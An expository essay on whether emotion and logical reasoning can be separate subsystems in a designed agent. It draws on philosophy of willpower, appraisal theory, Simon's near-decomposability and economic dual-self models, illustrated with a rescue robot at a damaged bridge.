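# Whether emotion and logical reasoning can be separate subsystems in a designed agent

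## What it means for emotion and reasoning to be separate parts of an agent

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot, or a program that trades shares. Someone who designs an agent with emotions, or with something that functions like them, has to decide whether the emotions are a separate decision process, running beside one that reasons about goals and consequences, or whether a single process does both jobs. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about which arrangement describes human beings, and psychologists and computer scientists have since joined the debate.

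For design purposes, an artificial agent has emotions if it has internal states whose causes and effects resemble those of human emotions. Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013) propose this criterion in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, without claiming that any existing machine feels emotions. They also point out that psychology has no accepted definition of emotion, and that a precise one would have to come from a correct theory. In the meantime, researchers work from typical examples, such as joy, fear, anger and pity. Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, designs a controller with emotion-like states and explicitly excludes a variable that a programmer has arbitrarily named "fear". To count as fear in the functional sense, the variable would have to respond to danger and change what the agent does about it.

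The idea of a divided mind goes back at least to Plato. In the *Republic*, Socrates considers a thirsty man who longs to drink but refuses because he has calculated that it is better not to. Socrates infers that the longing and the refusal come from different parts of the soul, which he eventually divides into reason, appetite, and spirit, the source of anger, shame and pride. Singpurwalla (2010) explains in *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic* that each part can set the ends of action. In the eighteenth century David Hume denied that reason can do this, and many philosophers now hold a broadly Humean view in which desires supply the goals and beliefs only show how to reach them. In 1967 Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed that emotion could serve a goal-seeking machine by interrupting it when something urgent came up. Later in the century psychologists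 developed dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, automatic judgement from slow, deliberate judgement, and some of them assigned the two kinds of process to separate systems. Singpurwalla sees an affinity between these theories and Plato's. In 2009 the psychologists Keren and Schul questioned the coherence of the two-system theories and the evidence for them in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*.

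### The parts, and an example

The *planner* is the part of an agent that compares actions by their predicted consequences and a stated goal. The *emotion component* evaluates the situation by its own criteria and pushes the agent towards certain actions. The *impulse* is the action or change in preference it is pushing for at a given moment. When the impulse and the planner's choice differ, the *arbiter* is the process that determines which of them the agent carries out. It may be elaborate reasoning or a single line of code.

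Suppose a rescue robot at a damaged bridge can either cross or turn back. Its planner gives crossing a value of 10 and turning back a value of 4. Its emotion component, which has only one emotion, fear, rates crossing at 1 and turning back at 8. Higher is better on both scales. The planner's values measure how well each action serves the rescue, after accounting for the predicted chance of collapse. The fear ratings depend on signs of danger, such as a shaking deck or a visible crack. The planner therefore chooses to cross, but the robot's impulse is to turn back.

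### Three ways to connect them

The robot's next action depends on how the two parts are connected. In an *override*, the arbiter replaces the planner's choice with the impulse once the impulse is strong enough. The robot crosses if its fear is below a certain level. Above that level it turns back, and the planner's 10 and 4 do not affect the outcome.

In a *perturbation*, the impulse adds to or subtracts from the planner's valuation of each action. Fear lowers the value of crossing and raises the value of turning back, and the arbiter just picks the action with the higher total. The robot turns back only if fear has enough weight. Someone has to set that weight, which is hard because the planner's 10 measures progress in a rescue, while the fear component's 8 measures something closer to safety. Neither component specifies how to convert between the two.

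With *emotion as evidence*, the planner always makes the decision and treats the emotional signal as information about the world. It uses the low rating for crossing to revise its estimate of the chance that the bridge will fall. If the fear component has a good record of identifying bad bridges, the estimate may rise enough that the planner prefers to turn back. If the component reacts to every bridge in the same way, its signal carries almost no information, and the robot crosses. The robot also crosses if the fear reflects only a crack the planner had already accounted for, since counting the same crack twice would be a mistake.

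All three designs can make the robot turn back in the same situation, so a single observation may not distinguish them, but a change in circumstances can. If more casualties turn up on the far side and the planner's value for crossing rises well above 10, the same fear may no longer be enough to turn the robot back under a perturbation, but it still will be under an override, provided it has passed the threshold. If a technician reports a fault in the fear component's vibration sensor, a planner that uses fear as evidence can discount the signal at once, while an override or a perturbation keeps acting as before unless the designer has provided a way to turn it down.

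These connections roughly match the effects psychologists attribute to human emotion. Reisenzein and colleagues sort most of the proposed functions into informational ones (emotion informs other parts of the mind about the value of events), motivational ones (it creates goals or reorders existing ones) and attentional ones (it directs limited processing power to whatever caused it). Emotion as evidence is an informational effect, while overrides and perturbations both give emotion motivational force. Attention fits less well, because a fear that makes the robot spend its computing time on the cracks changes what the planner works on before there are any values to add to or replace. Actual designs may also combine connections. In Borotschnig's controller, emotion-like signals bias the choice among broad policies such as "approach" or "flee", and other machinery turns the chosen policy into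 a concrete movement. This is closer to a perturbation than an override, although past experience also enters as a kind of hint.

### Three tests of separateness

Cognitive scientists call a relatively independent part of a mind a module, but they do not agree on what makes something one, as *Beyond modular and non-modular states* (2025) reports after decades of debate. The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew up the best-known list of properties in 1983. According to *The modular mind and psychiatry* (2025), it includes speed, specialisation in one type of information, a fixed neural architecture and "informational encapsulation", which means that knowledge held elsewhere in the mind does not influence the module's workings. Critics have called the list biologically implausible. For the design question, three narrower tests do more work:

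- Own criteria: does each part have its own objective, or its own standard of better and worse?
- Own state: does each part keep a state of its own over time?
- Separate change: can someone alter one part while the other works on in a known way?

The robot's fear component passes the test of separate criteria because it ranks the two actions by a different standard from the planner's. A detector that only reported "crack, two metres ahead" would fail because it would not rank the actions. The fear component does not need to be encapsulated to pass, since it could take the planner's beliefs about the bridge as input and still apply its own standard.

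The fear component has its own state if its ratings depend on past events as well as current sensor readings. If they depend only on current readings, fear is a formula that an engineer could copy into the planner's valuation without losing anything. If the alarm stays high for ten minutes after a near fall, or rises because a bridge gave way last month, the component holds a record that the planner may lack. Borotschnig's design has this kind of memory, storing past situations with emotional tags. The rest of the controller receives only a "hunch", a mood and a leaning towards some policy, with no access to the episode behind it.

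The test of separate change comes from experimental psychology. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, the psychologist Saul Sternberg looks for two factors, one that changes part A but not part B, and another that changes B but not A. For the robot, the first might be the sensitivity of the vibration sensor and the second an update to the map. The two parts are separate in this sense if turning up the sensor changes the fear ratings but none of the planner's own forecasts, and a new map changes the forecasts but none of the ratings. Finding such a pair of factors is good evidence of separate parts, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody has yet tried the right factors. Experimenters also have to show that the unaffected part stayed the same, and a noisy measurement that detects no change does not show this.

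Emotion and reasoning can pass the test of separate change without being two devices. Kersten (2016), in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*, stresses that the modules revealed by Sternberg's kind of method are operations that take place over time, "*actions* rather than *actors*". One piece of hardware could run a fear calculation and then a planning calculation, and an experimenter could alter either without changing the other. This is one reason to ask about each part's own state as well.

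### Near-decomposability

Each of these tests can be met to a degree. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and the interactions between them are weak but not negligible.

His illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are almost equally warm, but the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Formally, *r*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference between them. This rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall,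 and zero for cubicles that don't share a wall. In a table of these rates that lists cubicles from the same room side by side, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and no number outside the blocks exceeds some small value ε.

In any system with such a table, each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period and depends on them only in aggregate over a long one. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is therefore enough to track the building's temperature.

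In the robot, the fear component and the planner correspond to Simon's rooms, and the variables inside them correspond to the cubicles. If the two components interact weakly, an engineer can predict either one over the next second while ignoring the other. To predict the planner over an hour, the engineer needs perhaps one figure from the fear component, the general level of alarm. But if every route the planner considers changes the alarm, and every change in alarm affects which routes the planner considers next, many times a second, then the interactions between the components are as strong as those within them, and the division no longer helps anyone predict the robot. Simon remarks that the number of systems that qualify depends on how small one requires ε, the strength of interaction between parts, to be. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about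 whether emotion and reasoning are separate, because they need forecasts over different periods, such as a second and a month, or tolerate different errors.

Simon also gave a reason to expect such structure in nature. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts each. The other does not, so his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the second watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long per watch on average. Complex things with stable parts are thus the ones that have had time to evolve. This argument supports boundaries somewhere in an evolved mind, but not specifically between emotion and reasoning.

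Simon's paper hints at how that particular boundary could fail. He considered economies nearly decomposable except for consumption, which has strong links to most of the other subsystems, and he had to loosen the definition to accommodate it. Emotion might occupy a similar position. An agent can have clear internal boundaries without having one around its emotions. Borotschnig's controller, for example, has distinct modules, and one of his design constraints keeps learning within their boundaries. Yet emotional variables enter the appraisal of needs, the storing and retrieval of memories and the choice of action, and he holds that nobody could coherently specify the system without them.

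### Describing two systems and building two

Simon did not settle whether the world is hierarchic or only looks so because we cannot understand other kinds of system, although he thought the first was at least half the truth. The same doubt applies to agents, since describing one as having separate parts can be useful even if it was not built that way. Imagine a robot with a single network that turns camera images into movements, with no planner or fear component. If it crosses sound bridges efficiently but balks at shaking ones, even when crossing would be worthwhile, an observer may predict it best by attributing to it a plan and a competing fear. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms, this explanation is at the intentional level, where one explains behaviour by beliefs, desires and fears, perhaps only "as if" the system had them. The design level describes the representations and computations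 that produce the behaviour. Reisenzein and colleagues observe that most psychological theories of emotion belong to the intentional level, so we can learn little about the machinery from the success of such a theory. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (2021) attributes much of the dispute over mental modules to a confusion of levels: defenders meant only that the mind has specialised functions, but critics read them as making a claim at the intentional level.

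Parts of an agent can also be fairly separate in structure without being separate in function. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls a network functionally specialised to some degree if a given function consistently uses only one portion of it, and modular if the specialisation is very pronounced. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) tested whether building modularity into the architecture produces such specialisation, using a deliberately simple case in which sub-networks had more or fewer connections between them. Three measures of functional specialisation broadly agreed, and all of them rose as the structure became more modular. But only very sparse connections between the sub-networks ensured functional modularity, and a network with moderately high structural modularity could have almost none. A designer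 who labels one network "fear" and another "planner", links them with many connections and trains them together may end up with two networks that each do part of both jobs. Removing the one labelled "fear" would then damage the robot's route-finding as well.

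## Philosophical arguments for and against a divided mind

Philosophers infer the parts of a human mind from what people do, because there is no designer's diagram to consult. The best argument for a division between emotion and reasoning is that willpower seems to require a person to want two incompatible things most at the same moment.

### The puzzle of synchronic self-control

Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, introduces a puzzle about willpower with Sally, who is on a diet when a dessert cart reaches her table. According to the Law of Desire, a person who most wants to do something, and believes she is free to do it, will do it if she does anything intentionally at all. So if Sally's strongest desire is to eat a slice of key lime pie, she will eat it. If her strongest desire is to stay on the diet, she will leave the pie alone without needing willpower. Willpower makes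 no difference in either case, yet people seem to use it every day.

The puzzle concerns synchronic self-control, in which a person controls a desire while it is active. Diachronic self-control, in which a person deals with a temptation in advance, is much easier to explain. In *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers*, Watzl gives the example of an office worker who eats a banana before walking home so that she will not give in to cookies on the way.

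Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith proposed one solution in the 1990s. Their example is Frog and Toad, two characters from a children's book who cannot stop eating cookies although they care more about their health than about pleasure. Suppose that, as they look at the cookies, they find themselves picturing lumps of fat curdling in their stomachs, and their desire to eat fades. The picture comes from habit or temperament rather than intention, so no desire has to outweigh the desire for cookies to produce it. Kennett and Smith concluded that all synchronic self-control is "non-actional", meaning it consists of thoughts and feelings that people do not bring about intentionally.

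Sripada objects that resisting temptation feels like an effort and that people urge themselves on while doing it, which would be odd if there were nothing they could do. He also cites several dozen brain-imaging studies in which volunteers looked at pictures that provoke fear or disgust. Before each trial, they received a cue either to dampen their reaction, for instance by reinterpreting the picture, or just to look. Sripada argues that they could follow such cues only if they were regulating their emotions on purpose. That seems right, but the volunteers presumably had no strong desire to keep feeling disgusted, so the studies do not show people acting against their strongest desire.

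Mele (1998) also rejected the non-actional account. In his best-known example, Ian is watching golf on television although he thinks he should be painting the shed. He orders himself to get up, and he does. Ian's desire to watch competes with his desire to paint, because he cannot do both. But he can talk to himself while watching, so his desire to give the order only has to be stronger than his desire not to give it, which may be weak because he is hardly thinking about the advantages of keeping quiet. Once he has given the order, it can be enough to get him to paint.

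Sripada calls this kind of self-control "ancillary", because Ian exerts it alongside an action that serves the temptation. He thinks people are also capable of a stronger kind. In his example, Mike, who has feared dogs since a Labrador bit him as a child, is visiting his boss when her Labrador begins pawing at his legs. Mike's strongest desire throughout is to flee, but he judges that this would make a scene. He uses willpower to stay on the sofa, without even starting to flee, until his boss takes the dog away a few minutes later. Sripada calls this "full-blooded" willpower and argues that neither rival account allows for it.

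### Two motivational systems

Sripada's solution is to divide motivation into two systems. A deliberative system weighs outcomes or reasons, judges what to do, and produces a desire to do it. An emotional system, which includes drives and cravings, responds automatically to particular features of a situation. Its desires tend to persist even when the person judges them unwarranted.

Only the deliberative system can initiate willpower. Mike's desire to flee may be his strongest, but it doesn't count for or against the decision to resist. That decision depends on the balance of desires within the deliberative system, which favors staying put. Emotional desires can still affect the outcome. A craving may be too strong to suppress, or a person may decide that resisting is not worth the distress.

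Sripada compares willpower to a forklift to explain how a weaker desire can defeat a stronger one. A man who wants to raise a heavy load only needs a desire strong enough to make him press a button, because the forklift does the lifting. Similarly, a modest desire can set off regulatory processes that hold back a powerful one. If someone slipped Sally a pill that weakened those processes, she might resist the pie on Monday and eat it on Tuesday, even though both her desires were as strong as before.

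A builder could put this arrangement into the rescue robot at the damaged bridge. Under a perturbation that weights the planner's values and the fear ratings equally, crossing scores 10 + 1 = 11 and turning back scores 4 + 8 = 12, so the robot turns back. The builder could then add a damper that halves the fear ratings, and let the planner's values alone determine whether it is on. The planner rates crossing 10 and turning back 4, so the damper comes on. Crossing then scores 10.5 and turning back scores 8, so the robot crosses. (Economists' models of self-control usually add a penalty for acting against the impulse.) This machine involves no paradox, so a divided design can have something like full-blooded willpower.

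Sripada offers several reasons to think that people are built in a similar way. People use willpower to support their considered judgement against temptation, never the reverse. A dieter may need willpower to refuse cake, but not to eat it. Sripada also argues that because an animal often cannot tell how much time it has to decide, it benefits from having a fast process ready with a response while a slow one takes in more information and can overrule the fast one. This is an argument about good design, so it applies to robots too. Sripada also appeals to the dual-process theories that Keren and Schul criticised.

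His evidence that a person can resist a desire while it remains their strongest comes from exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly confront what they fear. His example is Paul, who is terrified of heights. After a dozen sessions, Paul climbs down the fire escape of a 20-storey building in a safety harness. Patients like Paul often rate their distress during exposure above 80 on a scale of 0 to 100.

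### Doubts about the division

Mele (2013), in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, replies that the label "ancillary" fits only some of his cases. A man with a cookie in his hand can tell himself to stop before he begins to eat, because turning an intention into a movement takes time. On Mele's view, successful self-control shifts the balance of motivation so that the person is most motivated to do what he thinks best. Mike's fear could remain intense but no longer be the desire with the most power over his behaviour.

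The same distinction between intensity and power weakens the evidence from Paul. His distress scores measure how he feels, and a dozen sessions have clearly changed him. Mele imagines that Paul's motivation to take the next step down has a strength of 51 and his motivation not to take it has a strength of 49. The distress scores don't rule this out, but Sripada needs the motivation not to take the step to be stronger.

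Mele also denies the asymmetry. Young Bruce judges that he should not join some other Cub Scouts in breaking into a neighbour's house, but he masters his fear and picks the lock. He seems to use willpower against his better judgement. Mele suggests that Sripada might reply that only commitments, which include intentions and decisions as well as judgements about what is best, can set off the regulatory processes. Bruce's decision to break in would count as a commitment, but the boundary would then be between commitments and desires, not between reason and emotion. Sripada is more confident that full-blooded willpower requires some division than that he has drawn it correctly. In the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, the philosopher Zina Ward writes that a view of this type "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on."

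*Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* (2020) accepts that the mind has several decision systems but argues that synchronic self-control is impossible. It objects that Sripada gives no rule for arbitrating between his two systems, so a person could apparently decide both to eat a pie and not to eat it. The decision sciences distinguish at least three systems: a hardwired one that approaches rewards and avoids punishments, a deliberative one that searches through possible sequences of actions, and a habitual one that relies on stored values from past outcomes. Under the rule the paper adopts, each system makes a partial evaluation and estimates its own accuracy, and the one most likely to be accurate takes charge. The agent then acts on its strongest desire, barring accidents, so people can control very strong desires but not their strongest.

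This disagreement is at least partly about when to measure the strength of a desire. In the robot with the damper, turning back scores higher before the damper comes on, and crossing scores higher afterwards. Someone who measures strength before the damper comes on will conclude that the robot overcame its strongest desire, while someone who measures it afterwards will conclude that it could not have done so, even though they agree about every step of the process. The paper's complaint is more useful as a requirement for builders, who have to include the arbiter in their design.

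Watzl thinks that the same abilities require no division. He describes attention as a flexible link between what people prefer and what they do. Someone tempted by a pastry shop can intentionally give her planned run a higher priority in her mind, which disconnects her preference for a cookie from action. Plato compared the self to a charioteer with two horses, but Watzl thinks motivation involves only the horses, with no charioteer. The psychiatrist George Ainslie also explains resolve without a separate faculty of reason. On his account, people keep their resolve by treating one choice as a test case for many later ones.

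*The atoms of self-control* (Sripada, 2020) describes the division on a smaller scale. An emotion or craving produces a stream of "response pulses", each typically lasting hundreds of milliseconds, which pull at attention, memory, thought or movement. Self-control is a skilled sequence of brief mental actions that block these pulses. Laboratory tasks can produce similar pulses without emotion. When experimenters ask people to look away from a moving cross, the tendency to look towards it returns on every trial, even after hundreds of trials. If this account is correct, the mind is divided between automatic responses and the control that can interrupt them, but the automatic responses include many unemotional processes as well as fear.

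### Hume on where goals come from

Hume argued against the other half of the division, a reasoning system with its own motives. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he held that reasoning discovers relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and matters of fact, such as what causes what. Neither discovery moves a person unless they already care about the result. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes. Since reasoning alone cannot produce an impulse, Hume inferred that it cannot oppose one either, and that only a contrary impulse can. He wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought people who describe a struggle between reason and passion are usually mistaking a calm passion for reason. Mike's concern for his career would be a calm passion, and his fear of the dog a violent one.

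A defender of Plato can reply that reason has ends of its own, and Sripada holds that a judgement about what to do can itself motivate. Hume's followers will ask where the standards for that judgement come from. In one version of deliberation that Sripada describes, the agent assigns each outcome a number for its desirability, and calculating with those numbers cannot explain why the agent desires one outcome more than another.

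If an engineer deletes the robot's goal, its planner can still forecast that crossing will take four minutes and carries a small risk of collapse, but it has no basis for ranking crossing above turning back. If the engineer then enters the goal of reaching the casualties, the planner can rank the options again, even though the goal came from the engineer and not from an emotion in the robot.

That does not refute Hume, because a person who cared about the casualties gave the planner its goal. The planner did not derive it from its map or its knowledge of bridges. Inside the robot, the goal turns forecasts into preferences, which is the job Hume assigned to the passions. But "passion" in Hume's sense covers desires of every kind, so a fixed goal can do that job without being an emotion, even in the functional sense. Hume's argument therefore shows that a planner needs values from somewhere,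 which a stated goal can supply, but not that it needs an emotion component.

### De Sousa on what gets considered

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa raised a different problem in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). He argued that emotions determine what people notice, which questions they pursue and which inferences they are inclined to draw. Once Othello is jealous, he treats a lost handkerchief as evidence of adultery. De Sousa connected this with the frame problem in artificial intelligence. A reasoner has a vast number of facts available, nearly all irrelevant to the decision at hand, and it would never finish if it checked each one for relevance. Logic determines what follows from a set of premises but not which premises to start from, and emotions help by limiting which facts the reasoner considers.

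If he is right, emotion has influenced reasoning before the two can come into conflict. Sripada discusses a man called Mack who runs from a dog without thinking, although he would have judged it better to stay if he had deliberated. Mack's fear never had to outweigh his judgement because it kept him from considering whether to stay. The effect could be harder to spot in the robot. If fear keeps it busy with the cracks, the planner may never evaluate a ford a little way upstream, and the arbiter cannot choose an option that has not been scored. The components would also do badly on Sternberg's test of separate change, because turning up the vibration sensor would now alter the planner's forecasts as well as the fear ratings.

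An obvious reply to de Sousa's argument is that an unemotional rule could choose what the robot thinks about. Chess programs use rules such as "examine captures first" to decide which moves to analyse, and nothing in such a rule resembles fear. A builder could give the robot a similar rule and use fear only to rate the finished options, but a fixed rule covers only the hazards the builder thought of. De Sousa's argument shows that any planner with limited time needs help choosing what to think about. The builder decides whether the emotion component provides that help, and the choice has a large effect on how separable emotion and reasoning are.

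### Does an emotion contain a judgement?

Appraisal theorists hold that emotion itself involves reasoning, or something close to it. The psychologist Richard Lazarus argued that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates what a situation means for their well-being. In experiments in the 1960s, he and his colleagues showed volunteers a film of a painful initiation ritual with different soundtracks. Commentaries that denied the pain, or described the scene with scientific detachment, produced less bodily arousal than one that emphasized the suffering. The pictures were the same, so the difference came from how the viewers interpreted them.

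Robert Zajonc took the opposite view in *Feeling and Thinking: Preferences Need No Inferences* (1980). He and William Kunst-Wilson had shown volunteers irregular octagons for about a millisecond each. The volunteers later did no better than chance at telling these shapes from new ones, but when asked which they liked more, they chose the old ones about 60% of the time. Zajonc concluded that feeling can arise without prior thought and that the two depend on partly independent systems. Lazarus answered that appraisal can be rapid and unconscious, and that a slight preference for an octagon is hardly an emotion. Zajonc objected that if appraisal can be undetectable, nobody can test the claim that it always comes first. By then they were largely arguing about how to define "cognition" and "emotion".

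Both positions correspond to robots that someone could build. In one, fear depends only on the vibration of the deck, so an engineer can replace the map without affecting it. In the other, the fear component takes the planner's estimate of collapse as its input, so a new map changes both the estimate and the fear. The second robot is less separable, but its fear component still has its own criteria, so an emotion can contain a judgement and belong to a separate component. The division depends on whether the planner and the emotion component share the same judgement. In people, reasoning and emotion often seem to involve different judgements. Paul may be quite sure that his harness will hold and still be terrified. An appraisal theorist can explain this by adding a second, automatic appraisal that Paul's considered opinion does not correct, but that brings back roughly the kind of division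 Sripada proposed.

### Shenhav's affective gradient hypothesis

Shenhav, in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, rejects the division more completely than any of these critics. He begins by sorting existing models of decision-making by the role they give to feelings:

- Feelings are a read-out of values that the mind has computed by other means. Happiness, for instance, may reflect how far recent rewards exceeded expectations.
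- Feelings are the source of learned values. A diner's enjoyment of a meal becomes a stored value that guides the next choice of restaurant.
- Feelings are an input to the decision. They may be "integral", as when someone considers how an outcome would feel, or "incidental", as when a mood with some other cause affects the choice.
- Feelings drive a separate "hot" system that competes with a "cold" one for control of action, as when a craving defeats a plan to eat well.

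An override gives the robot's fear the last of these roles, while perturbation and emotion as evidence are closer to the third. Models often combine several roles. According to Shenhav, they all assume that some form of value exists besides feeling, and he thinks this creates unsolved problems. If people can assess value without feelings, how do they do it, and how do they weigh the result against what they feel? If they derive value from feelings, how do they compare meals, films and partners on a single scale? The robot's builder faced a version of this problem when trying to weigh progress in a rescue against safety.

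Shenhav proposes instead that affect is the only form of value that drives motivated behaviour. He does not count habits that no longer depend on value as motivated behaviour. By affect he means feeling that varies along dimensions such as pleasantness and arousal. It can be neutral or fleeting, and a person can have several feelings at once. He uses this broad definition to answer the objection that people make most decisions without strong emotion.

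The mechanism starts from an internal model of possible situations. Every situation a person experiences, remembers or imagines has a feeling attached to it. Situations can come to mind because something in the surroundings prompts them or because the person deliberately searches for them, so affect can guide careful planning as well as impulses. A situation's feeling is more salient when the situation seems more vivid, likely or immediate. Each available action makes some of these situations more likely and others less so. Together they form a gradient, a kind of slope in many dimensions, and people act to move towards better expected feelings and away from worse ones.

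Shenhav's example is a researcher writing a grant application. She has in mind the elation of winning the grant, the misery of missing the deadline, her growing hunger and an unread email. Working on the application makes the elation more likely and the misery less likely. Opening the email would relieve some uncertainty, and lunch would relieve her hunger. She keeps writing as long as the expected feelings favour it, and switches tasks when a different feeling becomes more salient. Finishing the application is her goal only in the sense that this process keeps leading her back to it, so no separate part of her mind has to rank her goals.

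On this view, all evaluations involve affect, and the ones that seem "cold" involve less intense or less arousing affect. An apparent conflict between reason and emotion is a conflict between feelings about different outcomes, such as the pleasure of eating a dessert and the unpleasantness of being judged for gaining weight. Mike likewise feels awful staying near the dog, but the thought of embarrassing himself in front of his boss also feels awful. The stronger and more salient feeling prevails. Sripada could object that this leaves out Mike's active effort to resist. But Shenhav holds that expected feelings also determine how people direct their attention and how much mental control they exert, so he can treat the effort as another thing Mike does to avoid a bad outcome.

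The larger worry is that a definition of affect broad enough to include neutral and momentary feelings could fit any choice. But Shenhav makes some predictions that could fail. Measures of how people feel about outcomes should predict their choices better than objective estimates of reward do, and the brain may represent an outcome in overlapping ways whether it comes to mind automatically or through deliberation. He leaves open how far people can pursue a task or follow a rule without affect. He also acknowledges Zajonc, de Sousa and Antonio Damasio among his predecessors. Damasio proposed that bodily signals called somatic markers guide decisions.

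A goal that a builder has typed in is a bigger problem for Shenhav's hypothesis than for Hume's view. The robot prefers crossing to turning back because of two stored numbers, a 10 and a 4, and no feeling produced either one. The 10 is not affect in Shenhav's sense, which is something people can experience, and it does not even respond to events as a functional emotion would. Calling it affect anyway would make the hypothesis true of every possible agent and therefore uninformative. The hypothesis is false as a claim about all agents, but Shenhav proposed it as an account of living minds, whose values no engineer wrote, and the robot is not a counterexample to that.

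The builder still faces the problem that led Shenhav to his hypothesis. Once the robot also has a battery to recharge and a second group of casualties to reach, someone has to specify how much each goal matters or give the robot a way to work it out. A builder who copied Shenhav's solution would assign a positive or negative value to every situation the robot can predict, listing a collapsing bridge and an abandoned casualty in the same table. A single process would then choose the actions that lead to the best situations, so the robot would have no separate planner and fear component. An engineer could still remove the robot's fear by deleting the entries for danger, and the rest would keep working, even though fear was never a separate process.

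## Mathematical models with two competing objectives

Economists have modelled the mind as two parts, each with an objective function that assigns a number to every action. They add a rule for cases where the two functions favour different actions, so the model can be used to calculate when the agent will resist an impulse. In the simplest case, though, an agent with Shenhav's single table of values behaves identically to a planner with a separate fear component, which is a problem for a builder choosing between the two designs.

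### Planners, doers and selves

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed an early model with two competing objectives in 1981 to explain why people find it hard to save. They described a saver as a farsighted planner who wants money left for later and a series of "doers" who each care only about the present and want to spend it now.

Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2004), in *Animal Spirits*, proposed a two-system model that applies well beyond saving. A deliberative system assesses options against a person's broad goals, while an affective system covers emotions and drives. The two interact to produce behaviour, and many of the model's predictions concern conditions that shift influence from one to the other. Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, applied a model of this kind to waiting for rewards, taking risks and caring about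 what other people get.

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, treat self-control as a game between a patient long-run self and a sequence of short-run selves, each of whom lives for one period and ignores everything after it. In each period, the long-run self can first change the short-run self's preferences, which reduces utility for both, and the short-run self then does whatever it now prefers. The long-run self never acts on the world directly, and it cannot fix the preferences of later short-run selves in advance. For example, a dieter's long-run self would have to make dessert less appealing each time it was offered.

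These two selves get the same satisfaction from a slice of pie, and they disagree only because one of them also cares about next year. Unlike fear, the short-run self therefore has no standard of its own, and an engineer could build this self by copying the planner and giving the copy a very short time horizon. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's affective system is closer to the rescue robot's fear component.

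### The price of resisting an impulse

A short formula can represent the interaction between a deliberative and an affective system. The agent chooses the action x with the highest value of

U(x) − h[M(best) − M(x)]

U(x) is the planner's value for the action, and M(x) is the strength of the emotional pull towards it. M(best) is the strongest pull among the available actions. The bracket is therefore the pull that the agent forgoes by choosing x, and it is zero when the agent follows its strongest impulse. The number h is how much value the agent loses by exerting self-control, per unit of pull forgone.

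At the damaged bridge, the planner gives crossing a value of 10 and turning back a value of 4, and the fear ratings are 1 and 8, respectively. Turning back forgoes no pull, so it scores 4. Crossing forgoes 8 − 1 = 7 units of pull, so it scores 10 − 7h. The robot crosses despite its fear only if 10 − 7h is greater than 4, so h must be below 6/7, or about 0.86. For example, the robot crosses when h is 0.5, because crossing scores 6.5, but turns back when h is 1, because crossing then scores only 3.

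In people, h seems to rise when the mind is busy with something else, and Fudenberg and Levine include this effect in their model. Ozdenoren, Salant and Silverman (2006), in *Willpower and the Optimal Control of Visceral Urges*, add a second condition, recent self-control, which they model as draining a limited stock of willpower. A robot's builder can set h directly or make it depend on something the robot may run short of, such as computing time.

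A shakier deck changes the fear ratings, which are part of M, but does not raise h. Mele distinguishes the intensity of a fear from its power over behaviour. Here, M roughly corresponds to the intensity, and h to the rate at which intensity turns into power. The robot's choice depends only on h multiplied by the difference in M, so someone who sees it turn back cannot tell whether it was more afraid than usual or less able to resist.

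If h is zero, the planner decides alone. If h is very large, the robot obeys any fear, however weak, so the design becomes an override with a threshold close to zero. Some economic models switch between these extremes. In a model of addiction that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published in 2004, refusing a drug takes no effort in a "cool" mode but would take infinite effort in a "hot" mode, so a person in the hot mode always takes the drug. Fudenberg and Levine assume that the long-run self can always obtain the action it wants with a finite amount of effort.

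### One objective in place of two

Multiplying out the bracket turns the formula into

U(x) + hM(x) − hM(best)

The last term depends on which actions are available, but it is the same whichever one the robot takes. Removing it raises the scores of crossing and turning back by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. As long as h is fixed, an agent that maximises the single objective U + hM therefore makes exactly the same choices. The totals are 11 and 12 if h is 1, as in the equally weighted perturbation, and 10.5 and 8 if h is 0.5, as with Sripada's damper. The model with two competing objectives is a perturbation with weight h. Fudenberg and Levine make the corresponding point about their model: when the cost is proportional to the utility forgone, temptation is a sunk cost and does not affect which action the agent chooses.

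Suppose an engineer builds two robots. The first has a planner, a fear component and a value of 0.5 for h. The second has one table listing the first robot's totals for every situation it might meet, such as 10.5 for crossing the bridge and 8 for turning back. Both robots would make the same choices. An observer could also split the second robot's table into a "planner" and a "fear" in endlessly many ways, by making up any fear ratings and subtracting half of each from the total. Choices of this kind therefore cannot reveal whether an agent has two systems or one. To find out, someone would have to open the robots and try to alter one part without the other, as in Sternberg's test.

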